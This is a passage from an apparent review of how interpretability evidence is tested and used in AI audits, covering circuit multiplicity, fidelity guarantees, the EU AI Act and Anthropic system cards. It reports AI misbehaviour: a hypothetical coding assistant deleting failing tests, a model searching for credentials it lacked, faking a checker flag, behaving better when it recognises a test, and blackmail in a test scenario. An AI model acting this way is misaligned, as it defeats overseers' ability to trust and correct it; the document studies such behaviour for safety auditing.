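A score of 1 means that the edit changed the next-word probabilities as much as changing the cue itself, and 0 means no change in the expected direction. The two controls were a random direction with the same statistical spread as normal activations and a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled option labels. To pass, the real direction needed an effect reliably different from zero, and the control's effect had to be reliably less than half as large and between −0.1 and 0.1. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before looking at the test questions and chose the layer without using the results of any edit.

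| Model | Edit and score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Erasing, 0.0000 | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacing, 0.0001 | Detectable but negligible, and failed the comparison with controls |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Erasing, 0.0028 | Scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | Replacing, 0.0005 | Passed, but with a much larger edit than the controls |

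The choice of control matters. In the third model, the real edit had a clearly larger effect than the random direction, so the test would have looked like a success if that had been the only control. In the fourth model, the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which might explain the difference in their effects.

The scrambled control may be stricter than intended. Scrambling mixes up only the labels, so the control's directions still come from real differences between cues and may retain some information about the cue. If they do, part of the effect they reproduce comes from that information.

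The failures don't rule out that the explanations use the cue, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that this use is "not established". Each edit changed one direction at one position but left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, where the model could have used it directly. The design also changed the expert's choice while holding the answer fixed, which changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. Even a successful test would not have shown which of these two changes mattered.

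### Which swaps does a guarantee cover?

Researchers often watch a score as the runs come in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides intervals that, with 95% probability, contain the true average at every point in the experiment, so the researcher can stop at any time. The researcher can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, because the method reweights the results to keep the average correct.

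That average is always taken over a chosen distribution of inputs and swaps, and another distribution can give a very different result. One experiment compared a digit classifier that had 512 units in its second hidden layer with a simplified version that kept 256 of them. Each test swapped every retained unit with a fixed probability, then checked whether the two versions still agreed.

| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated agreement | Can the researcher certify at least 90%? |
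|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | Yes, after 64 runs |
| 50% | 68.9% | No |

At the higher probability, none of the 12 simplified networks tested could reach 90%. Both rows are correct, but they measure fidelity under different distributions of swaps, so a fidelity score means little unless the distribution is stated. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting results for several distributions.

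A guarantee about a score also doesn't establish which explanation is correct when several score well. On the indirect-object task, five circuits with 3 to 13 heads all met a 95% standard for restoring GPT-2 small's normal behaviour. The paper describes its contribution as solving an estimation problem and leaves the identification problem open.

### Tests on systems with known mechanisms

To find out which metrics give good scores to false explanations, researchers need systems whose true explanation they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a program, and a simulated computer processor. It compares more than 30 metrics on correct explanations and deliberately broken ones. Metrics based on matching outputs,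 sensitivity to inputs, or information in the internal states did not reliably detect the broken explanations.

Six smaller experiments each contained a subtle fault. Interchange accuracy, which checks only the final output, detected two of them. Méloux and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the causal abstraction error, which intervenes on several variables at once and can also compare intermediate values. This measure detected four of the faults when the researchers left the parts omitted from the explanation untested, and all six when they disturbed those parts as well. Disturbing an omitted part tests the explanation's implicit claim that the part has no influence.

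The number of interventions needed to detect a false explanation depended mainly on how rarely it failed. In one experiment, transformers ranked the tokens in a list, and the false explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest. In a list of ten tokens, this happens one time in ten, and about 25 interventions are enough to detect the failure with 95% probability. An explanation that fails on one input in a thousand would take a few thousand random interventions to detect, unless the researcher knew which inputs to test.

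Other groups need to confirm the new measure's perfect result, because the same researchers designed both the measure and the faults. Disturbing the omitted parts with random values can produce unnatural activations, and in one experiment it made the correct explanation look worse. The measure also does not test the mapping between explanation and network, so a sufficiently contrived mapping could still make a false explanation pass.

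## What could an audit based on weak tests get wrong?

A model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes a gap between what laws assume auditors can verify and what auditors can verify with the access they have to a model. It recommends that outside evaluators examine models' internals as well as their outputs.

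If the internal evidence comes from a weak test, an auditor can certify a false explanation:

1. The auditor believes explanation A, which predicts that ablating a component will stop an unwanted behaviour.
2. The auditor ablates the component, and the behaviour stops.
3. A rival explanation, B, made the same prediction, so the result is no reason to prefer A to B.
4. The auditor certifies A anyway, and readers of the certificate rely on predictions that A makes and B does not.

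An ablation result can look like confirmation of one explanation, A, even when it supports a rival explanation, B, equally well. Suppose the auditor starts by giving A and B a probability of 45% each and leaves 10% for the possibility that the component plays no part in the behavior. The ablation rules out that last possibility, so the probabilities of A and B both rise to 50%.

He and colleagues avoided this mistake by limiting each of their 220 certified claims to how well a set of attention heads performs on a specified test.

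### A coding assistant that deletes tests

Suppose a company's coding assistant is given 200 tasks, each with a failing test. It repairs the code in 160 and deletes the test in 40. An auditor zeroes a component, h, and the deletions stop. The auditor concludes that h carries the decision to delete the test (explanation A).

In fact, h carries a general-purpose signal that a test is failing and the task is unfinished. Another component, g, determines whether the assistant repairs the code or deletes the test (explanation B). Without the signal from h, the assistant treats the task as finished and does neither.

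| Measurement | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions with h zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs with h zeroed | about 200 | 0 |
| Swap of h into a task that normally ends in deletion, from one that ends in repair | repair | deletion |

The auditor counted only deletions. Counting repairs in the same runs would have exposed the mistake. The swap would have exposed it too. A test is failing in both tasks, so under B the swapped signals are identical. In a real model, the side effects might be harder to notice, because a general-purpose signal may matter in work the auditor never examines.

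The company might use the certificate to build an alarm that sounds whenever h is active. The alarm would sound on all 200 tasks, including the 160 honest repairs. It would stay silent if the assistant cheated when no test was failing, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

The company might instead release the assistant with h permanently set to zero. A user then writes, "The login test is failing, please sort it out." If that sentence reaches g by another route, the assistant resumes work and may delete the test, which the certificate implied could not happen.

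Suppose retraining moves the failing-test signal to a different component, and h is now always inactive. Someone who trusts the old certificate would conclude that the assistant has stopped cheating, although g still works as before.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

Two auditors may not even find the same circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a circuit-based statement about a network depends on choices that competent analysts could make differently. It tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John.

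Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement activations, the performance measure, the rule for setting the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might put in its technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. The main version of the statement specified whether early, middle or late layers dominated the circuit, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

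The plan contained 18,480 analyses. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit satisfied the size rule, so only the other 7,561 produced a statement.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum is over the different statements. For example, if six analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, F = 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 53%.

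The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit dominated by late layers.

Mahale proposes that a company should use such a statement only if enough reasonable analyses agree on it. The criterion is

share of analyses that give the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

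where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. Mahale calls a statement that passes "filable". With tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the commonest statement would need a share of 95%, 90% or 80%, and it had 41.1%. Even a version with only two possible statements reached just 72.9%.

Regulators could not solve this by standardizing a single choice. The performance measure had the most influence, but the flip rate was still 59.4% among analyses that used the same measure.

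### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Mahale calls the two most common statements contradictory, but part of the conflict comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The selected circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. A statement about where most of a large circuit lies may be compatible with a different statement about a small one.

Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, which is the fairer measure of how often analysts would disagree about location. It is still above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance.

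The circuit search does find some real structure. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the discovered ones disagreed about location in 27.1% of pairs and random ones in 38.2%. Over all sizes together, the random circuits had the lower flip rate, 67.7% against 73.2%, but random circuits with 1,000 or more connections all receive the same statement because each touches every attention head and MLP layer.

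The 27.1% average covers a wide range of flip rates. When the statement included circuit size, the flip rate was 45% for circuits with 10 connections, between 34% and 58% for those with 20 to 2,000, and zero for those with 5,000 or 10,000. Mahale's counts imply that about 87% of the disagreeing same-size pairs were pairs of 10-connection circuits. A careful auditor would reject these smallest circuits, because they gave the right answer only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names. Rejecting them would not eliminate the disagreement, because circuits of intermediate size also disagreed.

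The perfect agreement among the largest circuits is not reassuring either, since random circuits of that size also agree perfectly. The criterion measures only agreement, so analysts who all rely on the same weak test can meet it with a false explanation. A statement can also pass because it is vague. For example, "The behaviour depends on attention heads and MLP layers" would pass at any tolerance.

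The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not carried it out when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### What the AI Act asks for

Mahale quotes the AI Act accurately, but the quoted passages don't require a company to identify a circuit. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and lists this under the system's design specifications, next to the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. A company could plausibly satisfy this requirement by describing how it designed the system, without explaining what the network learned.

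The annex also requires an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. Neither text mentions circuits or requires those tools to reveal the network's internal mechanism.

*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. They can demand it from the deployer, such as a bank that uses the AI system, not from the company that built it. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

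Mahale also writes of companies "filing" documentation, but Article 11 requires them to draw it up before they sell the system and keep it up to date, so that authorities can assess compliance. It also lets the Commission amend Annex IV as technology advances, so a future version could require mechanistic evidence.

Under an amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament, these documentation duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. For now, Mahale's results therefore concern evidence that companies might choose to offer rather than evidence the Act requires.

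### Could the circuits be interchangeable?

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. If a network can route the same computation through several sets of connections, a search may return different sets on different runs. Mahale's flip rate would then partly reflect which set the search happened to find.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide strong evidence that this can happen. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran the circuit search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

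The models seemed to use a shared mechanism for rare and common tokens, even though the circuits found for each had different connections. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that they were interchangeable.

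A search that can't detect real differences would give the same result, so the researchers tested the search on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules, and in those six the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

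They also found that a circuit's accuracy could rise by up to 85 percentage points if the test kept all outgoing connections of the selected components instead of only the selected connections. An auditor who quotes a circuit's accuracy therefore has to say which test produced it.

Mahale's answer to the objection is to check whether the circuits get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average, counting a prompt as agreement if both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. If two circuits are each right on 70% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

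kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits. It stayed below 0.05 in every size group, although accuracy rose from 51% among the smallest circuits to 95% among the largest.

This shows that the circuits behave differently when run alone, but it is weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. The smallest circuits performed near chance, so their mistakes would be expected to be unrelated. The largest circuits made few mistakes, and those may depend on the values the researcher substituted outside the circuit.

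Bayat Makou and colleagues have more direct evidence about mechanisms than Mahale, because they moved connections and activations between conditions. But both results may be right. Mahale changed the method of analysis, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens and used a different task. Their test could also miss small differences, and they did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or inside a component.

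Neither outcome would justify a company's statement about early or late layers. If the circuits are interchangeable, the location in the statement depends on which one the search happened to find. If they aren't, different analysts are describing different things. The company also couldn't simply choose the circuit with the highest faithfulness score, because Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can score higher.

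### Unstated assumptions

The auditor of the coding assistant assumed, without saying so, that h does nothing except cause deletions. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal explanation over its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers routinely leave such assumptions unstated.

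The researchers first examined ten papers, chosen to cover four areas of interpretability. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have refuted a core assumption. Five presented a measure, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions needed for the measure to support that claim. Three more partly did this.

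Two people then independently coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a performance measure in place of an identification assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

These numbers are limited because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts and found the omission in prominent papers, but only one person coded it and the sample was not random, so it does not show how common the omission is.

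Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

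They apply this to the circuit for Mary and John. The assumptions would be that the circuit contains every route by which the model identifies the indirect object, that patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

In the coding example, writing down "h has no other function" would have given an auditor an obvious reason to count the repairs. But disclosing assumptions helps only if someone thinks of the right one, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

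*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about small circuits and a tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation for evidence on each point. This could catch a missing test, but a tool that reads only the explanation can't easily detect a rival that the researchers never considered.

### Evidence in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for its model Claude Mythos Preview includes a long section on evidence from inside the model. Much of this evidence concerns features, which are directions that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's activations. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

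The card's main intervention is steering, in which the researchers add a vector to the residual stream at every token and observe how the behaviour changes. Steering differs from a swap because they don't take the vector's strength from a donor input or predict a specific output for each pair of inputs.

| Claim about Claude Mythos Preview | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored | Observation only |
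| Vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions increase destructive actions, while vectors for frustration or caution reduce them | Steering, plus the same pattern in unsteered runs |
| Features linked to rule-breaking can suppress the behaviour they are linked to | Steering |
| Reducing the model's awareness of being tested moderately increases misbehaviour | Steering in reverse, with random vectors as a control |
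| The model sometimes reasons about a grader without mentioning it | Observation only |

The third claim shows that observation can mislead. In one episode, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model mostly stopped searching, often with an explicit refusal. Anthropic concludes that such features can encourage a behaviour in some contexts and inhibit it in others by making the violation more salient. An auditor who saw only that the feature was active might have concluded that it drove the search and recommended deleting it, which might have removed a restraint.

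For the last claim in the table, Anthropic used a model it had trained to describe activations in words. In one case, Claude was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations mentioned deceiving a checker. Anthropic warns that this method can invent details, and says it did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a checker affected what Claude did.

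The evidence on test awareness is stronger because it includes an intervention and a control. The researchers built three vectors by comparing otherwise similar prompts that were or were not about being tested, being monitored, or behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from the activations of an early version of the model. This had the largest effect on cooperation with human misuse and limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation.

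The random vectors came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. They help rule out the explanation that any similar disturbance increases misbehaviour. But the test-awareness vectors might also represent general caution, since a model may be more careful when someone is watching. Subtracting caution would increase misbehaviour whether or not the model behaves well because it recognises a test. A vector for caution in situations unrelated to testing would be a stricter control.

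The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an ablation that raises the same question. In a scenario designed to tempt a model into blackmail, researchers removed 28 vectors linked to awareness of being tested. The share of runs in which the model said it recognised a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The vectors clearly affect the model's behaviour, but the ablation doesn't show why. The model may have held back before the ablation because it recognised a test, or the vectors may also carry a more general wariness.

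A swap could help to separate these accounts by replacing the values for these vectors with those from a scenario that the model treats as real but that calls for just as much caution. Blackmail should become more common if recognising the test held the model back, and the rate should stay the same if caution did.

Anthropic's later cards also use internal evidence. In the summary of its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported interpretability analyses indicating that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. An active feature can support that claim as a description of what the model represents, but showing what the representation does would take an intervention. In its September 2026 card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put its analyses of internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. They serve there as a check on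 behavioural tests, a more modest role than certifying a mechanism.

### When an audit does not need a unique explanation

Many audits need only to predict or control a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability research, which aims at useful safety interventions, from the search for a complete mechanistic understanding. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly called its interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

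In a pragmatic certificate for the coding assistant, the auditor would report that, with h zeroed, the assistant deleted no tests in 200 tasks and repaired nothing. The certificate would leave out both explanations, and the result holds whether A or B is right. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the assistant's real work, the auditor can add with 95% confidence that the deletion rate with h zeroed is below 1.5%. After retraining, the auditor can repeat the test.

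Such an audit still needs evidence that interpretability methods improve it. *Pando* (2026) warns that evaluations without suitable controls can reward plausible explanations that don't improve predictions of behaviour, or credit an interpretability method with finding information that the auditor could have obtained by prompting the model. A fair test would compare auditors who have the internal evidence with auditors who can only prompt the model, and score both on how well they predict its behaviour on new inputs.

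The pragmatic certificate covers only the kinds of situation the auditor sampled. Yet auditors want internal evidence largely because some situations are hard to sample, such as rare emergencies or cases where the model can tell it isn't being tested. Predictions about those situations have to come from an explanation. If the user's message about the failing login test was not among the 200 tasks, the auditor can't use the count of deletions to predict how the assistant will respond to it. Explanation A predicts that the assistant will make a repair, while explanation B allows that it may delete another test.
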